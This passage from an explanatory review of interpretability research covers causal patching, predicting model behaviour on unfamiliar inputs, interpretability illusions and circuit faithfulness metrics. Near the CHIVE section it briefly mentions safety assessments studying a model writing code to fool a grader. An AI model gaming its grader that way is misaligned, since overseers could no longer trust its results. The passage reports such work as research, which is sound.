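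Interchange intervention training requires the most from the researcher, who must supply a correct causal model and choose which activations to match to its variables. In the digit task, each variable had to be matched to the quadrant above its digit, and later layers didn't work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applied the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different mappings can give different results. If the causal model is wrong, the training will still push the network to follow it, and high interchange intervention accuracy won't reveal the mistake. Anyone who can write a correct causal model can also use it to label new data, which worked nearly as well in the digit task.

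Selecting components requires less prior knowledge, but choosing the wrong ones can make the model worse. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked sparse features while fine-tuning a medical language model. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

Wrong labels harmed CCW-Net more than missing ones. In a larger version of the aircraft model, labelling only 10 per cent of the data reduced the share through the correct concepts from 97.3 to 93.3 per cent, a difference within the noise. Making 10 per cent of the labels wrong reduced it to 71.6 per cent, though the model's accuracy at recognising the concepts barely changed.

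The list of concepts can also be wrong. Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept, which should have carried none of the effect, to the smaller aircraft model. It carried 98 per cent of the effect without the penalties and still carried 28 per cent with them, although the penalties helped far more here than in the main comparison.

SHIFT is the only one of the four methods that doesn't require anyone to name the relevant or unwanted concepts beforehand. A person only has to recognise an irrelevant feature when it appears among the important ones. That was manageable with 67 features, but a larger model or a more complicated task could produce far more, including some that no one can confidently label.

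## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from internal mechanisms

If researchers know which components produce a model's right answers on familiar prompts, they may be able to tell when the model will go wrong on unfamiliar ones. They could check a single answer, using the model's activations on the new input to help judge whether it is right. They could also forecast, from familiar inputs alone, how the model will handle a kind of input that nobody has tried. Causal components have worked well for checking answers. The evidence on forecasting is more limited, and some useful predictors there have no clear causal role.

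### Checking an answer against the mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly. They used five tasks for which earlier work had proposed a simple causal model, in the sense of causal abstraction.

| Task | What the model must do | Variable located in the network |
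|---|---|---|
| IOI | give the name that occurs only once in a sentence | whether that name came first or second |
| PriceTag | say whether a price lies between two bounds | the result of each comparison |
| RAVEL | name the country a city is in | the country |
| MMLU | answer a multiple-choice exam question | the position of the chosen option |
| UnlearnHP | obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | whether to refuse |

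They located each variable with distributed alignment search, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The first of their two predictors, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt. Save its answer and the activations that hold the variable. Suppose the prompt names Mary and then John, and the model answers "Mary", the first name.
2. Take a prompt that the model is known to answer correctly, such as one that names Anna and then Tom, where the answer is "Tom".
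3. Run this second prompt with the saved activations patched in. If they carry "first", the answer should change to "Anna".
4. Repeat with other verified prompts. The score is the share of patched runs that give the answer the causal model predicts.

A low score suggests that the model reached its answer on the new prompt in a different way, which is less likely to be reliable. The test can use the model's own answer in step 1, so it doesn't require knowing the correct one. But it would then miss errors where the model stored the wrong position and used it in the normal way.

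The second predictor, value probing, trains a linear classifier on verified prompts to distinguish the variable's possible values (such as "first" and "second"). The score for a new prompt is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value, which should be low if the activations lie between two values or far from all of them. Once the variable has been located, value probing needs no patching.

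Huang and colleagues compared these two methods with others that don't use causal information. One measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Another, correctness probing, trains a linear classifier on activations, usually those at the last token of the prompt, to separate right answers from wrong ones. Unlike the two new methods, it needs examples of wrong answers.

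### Scores on familiar and altered prompts

Huang and colleagues created unfamiliar inputs by changing details that should not affect the answer, and they chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. These inputs are unfamiliar compared with the prompts used to find the mechanism, but the model's training data may well have included similar text.

The table gives one such change for each task. Each cell shows the score on familiar prompts, then on altered ones. A score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions each time, which favours that method.

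| Task and change | Model's confidence | Correctness probe, last token | Correctness probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, another currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.91 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| RAVEL, different example cities | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
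| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On familiar prompts, an ordinary probe at the last token outperformed counterfactual simulation in three of the five tasks, so knowing the mechanism gave no general advantage. On altered prompts, counterfactual simulation scored highest in every row of the results table, and on eight of the ten changes Huang and colleagues tested. They report an average improvement of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods.

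The advantage of counterfactual simulation grew with the size of the change. RAVEL prompts include example cities before the one in question, and the researchers drew these examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 per cent, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the confidence score reached only 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

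### How much of the gain comes from causal role

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its output can reliably signal its behaviour. The comparison with counterfactual simulation can't establish this by itself, because that method differs from the others not only in its choice of activations but also in rerunning the model many times and starting with a causal model of the task.

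A fairer comparison applies the same method, correctness probing, to causal and other activations. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the located variable was at the last token, so the two probes read from the same place and got nearly identical scores. Across the six changes in the other three tasks, the probe on the causal variable beat both the last-token probe and a probe on the remaining activations in five, although one margin was small (0.86 against 0.84). In the sixth, a reworded version of the name task, the probe on the remaining activations did better (0.75 against 0.67). Using causal activations therefore usually helps, but by less than the gap between counterfactual simulation and the ordinary methods suggests. Value probing also used the causal variable, and it often predicted worse than the model's confidence.

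Passing patching tests did not guarantee good predictions either. Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions until that accuracy approached 1. But some representations in earlier layers predicted poorly despite having strong causal effects. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might identify a city correctly and then recall the wrong country.

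Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computing power, because it multiplies the computation needed to generate an answer by the number of verified prompts. The researchers did not have enough to run it on their 70-billion-parameter model. The method works best when the causal model covers most of the task. On MMLU, whose subjects range from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, and the gain over confidence was small.

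### Forecasting a rule from familiar inputs

All these methods need the model's activations on the new prompt, but a forecast has to be made without them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example where a forecast would be useful. A translation model may represent gender directly, or it may use a person's profession as a proxy for gender. Both interpretations can be reproducible on familiar data, and only their different predictions for out-of-distribution inputs can show which one to act on.

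Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a simple setting in which to test such forecasts. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well:

- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: the counts are equal, and no point in the string has more closing brackets before it than opening ones.

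Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings that satisfied only the first. One such string is "())(", in which the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets runs 1, 0, −1, 0 from left to right. The final counts match, as the first rule requires, but the string breaks the second rule because its third bracket has no earlier opening bracket left to close.

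The transformers had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random starting weights and the order of the training data. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, but their accuracy on the new strings, with nesting taken as the correct rule, ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

Sixty-six models followed the equal-count rule perfectly, 61 of them with a single layer. Another 28 models followed nesting on at least 90 per cent of the new strings, and all of these had two or three layers. Eighteen one-layer models judged a new string by its first bracket. This rule gets half of the invalid familiar strings wrong, so the models can't have relied on it for familiar strings, and testing them on those strings would not have revealed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from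 early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

To predict which rule a model would follow, they looked at how its heads distributed attention when it read the end of a familiar string. They called a head hierarchical if it separated the positions that break the nesting condition from those that don't, by giving one group more attention than the other, on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both.

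Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head followed nesting on most of the new strings. However, the test found such a head in only 68 per cent of the models that followed nesting.

The forecast must be compared with a guess based on how each model was trained. The score in the next table is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen non-nesting model. In the first column, the predictor's training data included other models with the same settings. In the second, it included none with the same combination of depth and weight decay.

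| Information used | Similar models seen | New depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models like those already studied, the training settings predicted behaviour better than the internal evidence did. When the settings were new, the attention patterns were more useful, though much less accurate than they had been on familiar settings. General statistics, such as how concentrated attention is, predicted behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, even though the statistics don't measure nesting and the heads are easier to understand.

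### A pattern that predicts a rule it may not implement

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models needed these attention patterns. They removed the patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, and left the rest of the network in place. A transformer can in principle still check nesting with uniform attention.

The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting condition. Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the final position also breaks the condition, and otherwise attend to the positions that satisfy it. Both types were more common in models that followed nesting. Flattening attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow nesting less, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply the rule. It made models with sign-matching heads follow nesting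 more, so the attention pattern had been suppressing the rule, even though models with that pattern were more likely to follow it. Replacing attention with its average pattern, or ablating one head at a time, gave the same result.

This reversal weakens a causal reading of the forecast less than it seems to, because it depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster could not yet have observed. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the forecast does, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on the new strings. The two classifications differ because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones.

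A second experiment is a cleaner case of prediction without a measurable effect. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. A model could move the main verb's auxiliary to the front or move the first auxiliary, and both rules gave the same result on all the training sentences. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", however, the first rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and the second produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?".

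Models with an early head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences were more likely to apply the correct rule to new ones. Ablating those heads changed performance on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. Knowing whether a model had such a head improved prediction only modestly. The published figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly used the correct rule, so always predicting it would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Predicting it only for models with the head would have been right about 72 per cent of the time.

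### When a non-causal predictor is enough

Hierarchical heads may predict that a network has learned nesting without helping it apply the rule, because the same training may produce both. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. Li and colleagues consider this possibility for the sign-matching heads. They also suggest that the heads may help on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones.

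So a component can predict behaviour without causing it, as long as the correlation between them still holds where the prediction is used. A causal role is one reason to expect that it will. The bracket models all came from one training procedure, which kept the correlation between heads and rules fairly stable. When the settings changed, the head's score fell from 0.85 to 0.73. The language-model tasks instead required a signal that separated right from wrong answers within one model after the wording had changed. A feature that had only correlated with right answers under the original wording could easily stop doing so.

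Self-repair further complicates prediction, because backups that hide a component's contribution on familiar inputs may fail on new ones. In the bracket experiment, flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24), so ablating heads only on familiar strings would have revealed little about what they did on new ones.

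### Whether the same neurons handle related sentences

Predicting behaviour from a known mechanism is easier if the model uses that mechanism for related inputs. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) tested this early on in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They adapted Vig and colleagues' gender-bias procedure to verb agreement, for instance by changing "athlete" to "athletes" and measuring how far the model's preference moved from "confuses" to "confuse". They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

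In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the layers that carried the effect depended on whether the subject was next to the verb. When it was, the indirect effects of the most important neurons kept increasing towards the later layers. When anything came between them, the effects peaked at the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the end. A single adverb was enough to produce the second pattern, so studying only sentences like "The athlete confuses" would have given the wrong picture of how the models process "The kids gently admire". Adding an adverb did not make the models worse at agreement and in fact increased the total effect, perhaps because adverbs signal that a verb is coming.

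In XLNet, the pattern was similar for all six structures. Finlayson and colleagues conjecture that this is because XLNet is trained on many different orderings of the same words.

Finlayson and colleagues also compared the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest effects in each layer, and found that structures linguists would consider similar tended to share more of these neurons. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they highlighted the layer in each model that best matched their expectations and measured neurons one at a time. The GPT-2 gender results show that single-neuron effects can badly misrepresent the effect of a group.

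A follow-up, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022), found the same two patterns across languages. In models that predict text word by word, different languages also shared neurons for agreement. Mechanisms can evidently carry over from one language to another, yet adding an adverb can change them. The factual-recall mechanism carried over only partly from text to speech, which also suggests that the apparent similarity of two inputs is a poor guide to whether a model processes them with the same mechanism.

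### A competition on mathematical reasoning

The tasks so far are simple enough that researchers could write down the right rule. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a harder test, a competition planned for the NeurIPS machine learning conference. It uses leading models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which models solve olympiad problems. Competitors are given a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions of it.

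The organisers generate the altered versions from templates. In one geometry problem, the side lengths of a triangle become variables, and a short program computes the right answer for any permitted values. They label a model non-robust on a problem if it fails most of the altered versions, and leave out unclear cases. They plan to use 180 problems and at least eight models, which would give about 1,200 training examples and 240 test examples. The test problems remain private.

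The final leaderboard is due on 1 December 2026, so the results available in October are the organisers' own baselines. On a sample of problems and one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last input token was right 58.4 per cent of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10.1 points respectively, so it is uncertain which method is more accurate.

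Neither baseline identifies a causal mechanism. The rules also let entrants use the model's output probabilities and other external statistics, so a high score alone would not show that understanding the mechanism had helped. To show that, a mechanism-based entry would have to beat the best entry that uses only such statistics.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Outside such controlled tasks, nobody usually knows which features of a prompt matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a system that looks for them automatically. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and the system is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four stages:

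1. Sample 30 responses from the target model to each of many prompts.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent (a model that can run experiments) try 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling new responses each time to see how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have another model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma made an error in code for generating a random number. A model-written explanation attributed the error to misleading parameter names, which implies that renaming the parameters should prevent it. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat such explanations as ground truth, because a model wrote them, and base their evaluation only on the measured effects of the edits.

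They used these measurements to test three tools for reading activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, and an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about them. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult one of the tools up to five times, but none of these did better than a predictor without a tool. This result held for two target models, three families of predictor and various attempts to get more out of the tools.

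The tools sometimes helped. In the random-number case, one tool's output described the model as probably generating an integer between "min" and "max", which pointed to the parameter names. But in other cases the output omitted relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled the gains. The outputs usually described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed. They almost never indicated whether the feature caused the behaviour, so the predictor had to guess.

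This result is compatible with the success of counterfactual simulation, which used patching both to locate the relevant variable and to test each answer. The CHIVE predictors could read activations but not change them, and they had no causal model of the behaviour to start from. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations instead of running experiments, but it does not show whether patching would have helped.

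Karvonen and colleagues also point out that most of the behaviours were simple, and that anyone able to sample from the model could have tested the edits directly. Anthropic uses similar tools in its published safety assessments to study more complicated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. The tools may be more useful there because a clean experiment is often hard to design. The researchers still advise treating causal claims based on tool outputs as only suggestive.

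The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. They then gave the models prompts with a planted hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and asked whether removing the hint would change the answer. Both models predicted this substantially better than their untrained versions, although the training data contained no such hints. They also improved on investigations held out of training, including some built from a different source of transcripts.

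This transfer is broader than in earlier work, where models trained on one hint format generalised to another. The improvement does not necessarily mean that the models learned to inspect their own mechanisms, since they could also have learned from thousands of examples which kinds of edit tend to matter. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour produced weaker and more mixed results.

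## When an intervention creates a state the network never uses

A patch inserts activations from one run into another, which may create a state that no real input produces. The output can then change through connections that have no effect in ordinary runs.

### A patch along the diagonal

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate the problem using a component that holds two numbers, (a, b). Suppose the first number, a, records some feature of the input as +1 or −1, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, b, would affect the output, but it is 0 on every real input. The component is therefore always at (−1, 0) or (1, 0) and carries none of the feature's effect on the output.

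Let the state be (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the counterfactual input. There are four ways to patch it:

| What one patches | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| b alone | (−1, 0) | unchanged |
| both numbers | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| the diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | changes |

To patch along a direction, we split each state into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, then replace only the first part:

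- Base: (−1, 0) = (−½, −½) + (−½, ½)
- Counterfactual: (1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½)
- Patched: (½, ½) + (−½, ½) = (0, 1)

The patch turns a difference in a, which the network doesn't use, into a change in b, which it does. Makelov and colleagues call a's direction causally disconnected and b's dormant. Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1), gives (0, −1) and pushes b the opposite way, so the two changes cancel when the whole component is patched.

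A small linear network shows how convincing such a patch can look. It turns an input x into three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Run it on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

- Patching h₃ gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5.
- Patching the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

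Both patches produce the output we would expect from a component that stores x. Interchange intervention accuracy is perfect for both, so we can't tell from it which one the network uses.

### The same effect in GPT-2

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer therefore have no effect on later computation.

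Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect object task, where the S-inhibition heads signal to the name movers whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search on the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and on the residual stream just after that layer. Both locations are between the two groups of heads.

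They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along the rest. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that the name movers don't read. The first column below gives the average fall in the logit difference between the two names, where a fall of 100 per cent would make the two logits equal. The second gives the share of patches after which the model predicted the other name.

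| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, even though patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part. In the residual stream, patching the learned direction and patching the whole stream gave consistent results, and removing the disconnected part made little difference. The learned direction was also similar to the one that the name movers' attention was most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78, where 1 means the same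 direction).

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. In the most telling check, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and trained a new direction in this random layer. Patching along that direction changed the random layer's output, and they added this change to the real layer's output. The logit difference fell even more than before. A direction that works in a random layer can't be evidence of something the original layer had learned.

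They expect this to be common because whenever one component sends a feature to another through the residual stream, the MLP layers in between also receive it, whether or not they use it. The hidden values of those layers will usually contain a disconnected direction that varies with the feature and a dormant direction that can reproduce its effect.

The same mechanism may explain why edits to facts succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little. In GPT-2 XL, a learned MLP direction could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. In layers 20 to 35, ROME edits closely resembled a related intervention on a single direction. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit may therefore work by activating a dormant path through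 a layer that never stored the fact, which is not a defect when the purpose is to change the model.

### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that earlier layers determine which directions vary between inputs, while later layers determine which directions affect the output, and these need not be the same. A genuine representation will therefore usually have some disconnected part, and a test that penalises this can reject directions the network uses.

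They demonstrate this on the small network above, using h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which loses 80 per cent of the effect.

That figure depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line through the remaining part, which means stretching that part back to length 1, and the output then reaches 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling makes the loss larger, but it actually makes the loss smaller. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the diagonal of h₁ and h₂, however. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Neither version of the test singles out the diagonal in this network, so Wu and colleagues' general objection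 still holds after the correction.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from language models. They reproduced the result for the MLP direction, but consider an interchange intervention accuracy of 4 per cent a failure to find anything, because they routinely see far higher values. A large fall in logit difference can also mean little. If the probabilities of two names move from 50.5 and 49.5 per cent to 50.25 and 49.75, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same.

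This last objection is weaker in the actual case. GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7 per cent is roughly 1.5 logits, which cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Several heads normally send this signal together, so a single component can matter without changing the prediction on its own.

Their criticism of Makelov and colleagues' factual experiment is stronger. That experiment trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may have learned only to return the second fact's answer. If so, we would learn little from it about how the model recalls facts in general.

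The two sides agree on the algebra and expect such directions to be common, but they disagree about what an explanation should include. Makelov and colleagues think an account of GPT-2 should leave out the layer 8 MLP, because the layer as a whole does not help with the task and it seems unlikely that so many layers contain strong signals that happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. The random-weights result supports Makelov and colleagues on what training put into the layer, but the MLP direction is still a correct, though weak, answer to the question of where one can control the output.

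### How far patched states stray

An unnatural state does not by itself discredit the patch that created it. Even the patch on h₃ produced (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce because h₁ and h₃ are always equal without a patch. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study how often interventions create such states and when they matter.

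Swapping single coordinates between natural states almost guarantees a state the network never uses. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that avoid this are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the others, which is rarely true of a network's activations.

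To measure divergence in practice, they compared a set of patched states with a set of natural ones. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. The distance between two sets of natural states served as the baseline. They tested three kinds of intervention on language models from the Llama family:

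- adding the average difference between two classes of activations
- replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- patching a subspace found by Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns the size of the subspace.

All three methods produced states further from the natural ones than the baseline did, even where the intervention changed behaviour as intended. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods or their findings.

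### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence from natural states is harmless to most claims about behaviour if it does not affect later computation. For example, if a layer uses only the difference a − b, adding 1 to both numbers does not change the layer's output. Suppose instead that the network uses only the sign of the second number, and its natural states include (1, 1) and (3, 3). Patching the second number from (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output is the same because the second number is still positive.

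Pernicious divergence gets the expected answer in the wrong way. Grant and colleagues construct a network that receives four numbers and has three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 if its input is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if any unit is active, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The intervention adds this difference to a B state to turn it into an A state.

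| State | (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

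The intervention changes the answer from B to A both times. For the first B, however, it does so only by activating unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises an A. If we move the first patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), unit 3 becomes inactive and the answer returns to B.

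The hidden unit can also cause trouble later. Suppose that a final layer computes three scores and picks the highest, with ties going to A:

- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + context − 1

Here "context" is a number from elsewhere in the prompt. When it is 0, the first patched state gives A, as intended. When it is 1, the same state gives C, although both natural A states would still give A. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Testing the patch only with context 0 would miss it, and nobody can test every context.

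Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a" pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway that does it. The intervention above supports the claim that unit 3 is "a" pathway to the answer A, because the unit can produce that answer, but not the claim that it is "the" pathway.

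### Training patches to stay near natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second objective to the search for a subspace. For each patch, they take natural states that already have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have, and average them. This average is the counterfactual latent vector. The added loss is

½ × (distance from the patched state to the average)² − ½ × (cosine similarity between them)

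The researcher chooses how much weight this gets compared with the usual objective of producing the right output.

In the diagonal example, the natural state with the feature at +1 is (1, 0). The diagonal patch gives (0, 1), which is 1.41 away, so the loss would penalise it. Patching only a gives exactly (1, 0) but leaves the output unchanged, so staying close to natural states isn't enough. A good patch has to do well on both objectives, and no patch can here, which is the right result for a component that carries no effect.

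Grant and colleagues first applied the loss to a Llama-based model that judges whether a price lies within a range. When they gave the loss a small weight, the patched states moved closer to natural ones and interchange intervention accuracy did not fall.

They then tested a version of the loss that applies only to the subspaces thought to carry the variables. They trained a small network to classify artificial activations from ten classes, with two informative dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. Training the alignment on outputs alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the informative dimensions. Training it only on the new loss reduced this to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99 per cent in both cases.

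For the out-of-distribution test, they made one group of four closely spaced classes and another of four widely spaced ones, and trained a separate classifier on each. They then learned an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. Alignments trained with the new loss transferred better than those trained on outputs. This test measures whether an explanation carries over to new data, not whether the classifier does.

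The result is encouraging but narrow, because both groups used the same two informative dimensions by design. The method also requires a causal model good enough to label which natural states should match. The loss penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

### Circuit scores depend on what replaces the rest

Tests of whole circuits face a related problem, because they overwrite everything outside the circuit at once. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect object circuit, which had originally recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference.

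Seemingly minor choices about how to ablate moved the score above 100 per cent or below 0. Ablating the connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every token position, regardless of the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the score. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

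Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/3, or 83 per cent. Averaging the separate percentages, 200 and 60, gives 130 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the original study had used the first method and that the second gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

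Even when a network's algorithm is known, whether a connection seems necessary can depend on the intervention. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled directly from short programs. One transformer computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when its values are replaced with those from another input, because the position information stays intact, but it seems essential when the values are set to zero, because that information is destroyed.

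Earlier work had scored three automatic search methods against the circuit that zero ablation implies, although the methods themselves replaced activations with values from other inputs. None fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that matches this kind of replacement and adapted two of the methods to ablate connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Neither circuit is wrong, but the zero-ablation circuit includes working out the position as part of the task, while the other takes the position as given.

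### What a careful experimenter can conclude

A successful patch shows that setting a component to a certain value, while the rest of the network is in a certain state, changes the output in a certain way. That may be all someone needs to know to steer or edit a model, provided they test the change in enough contexts.

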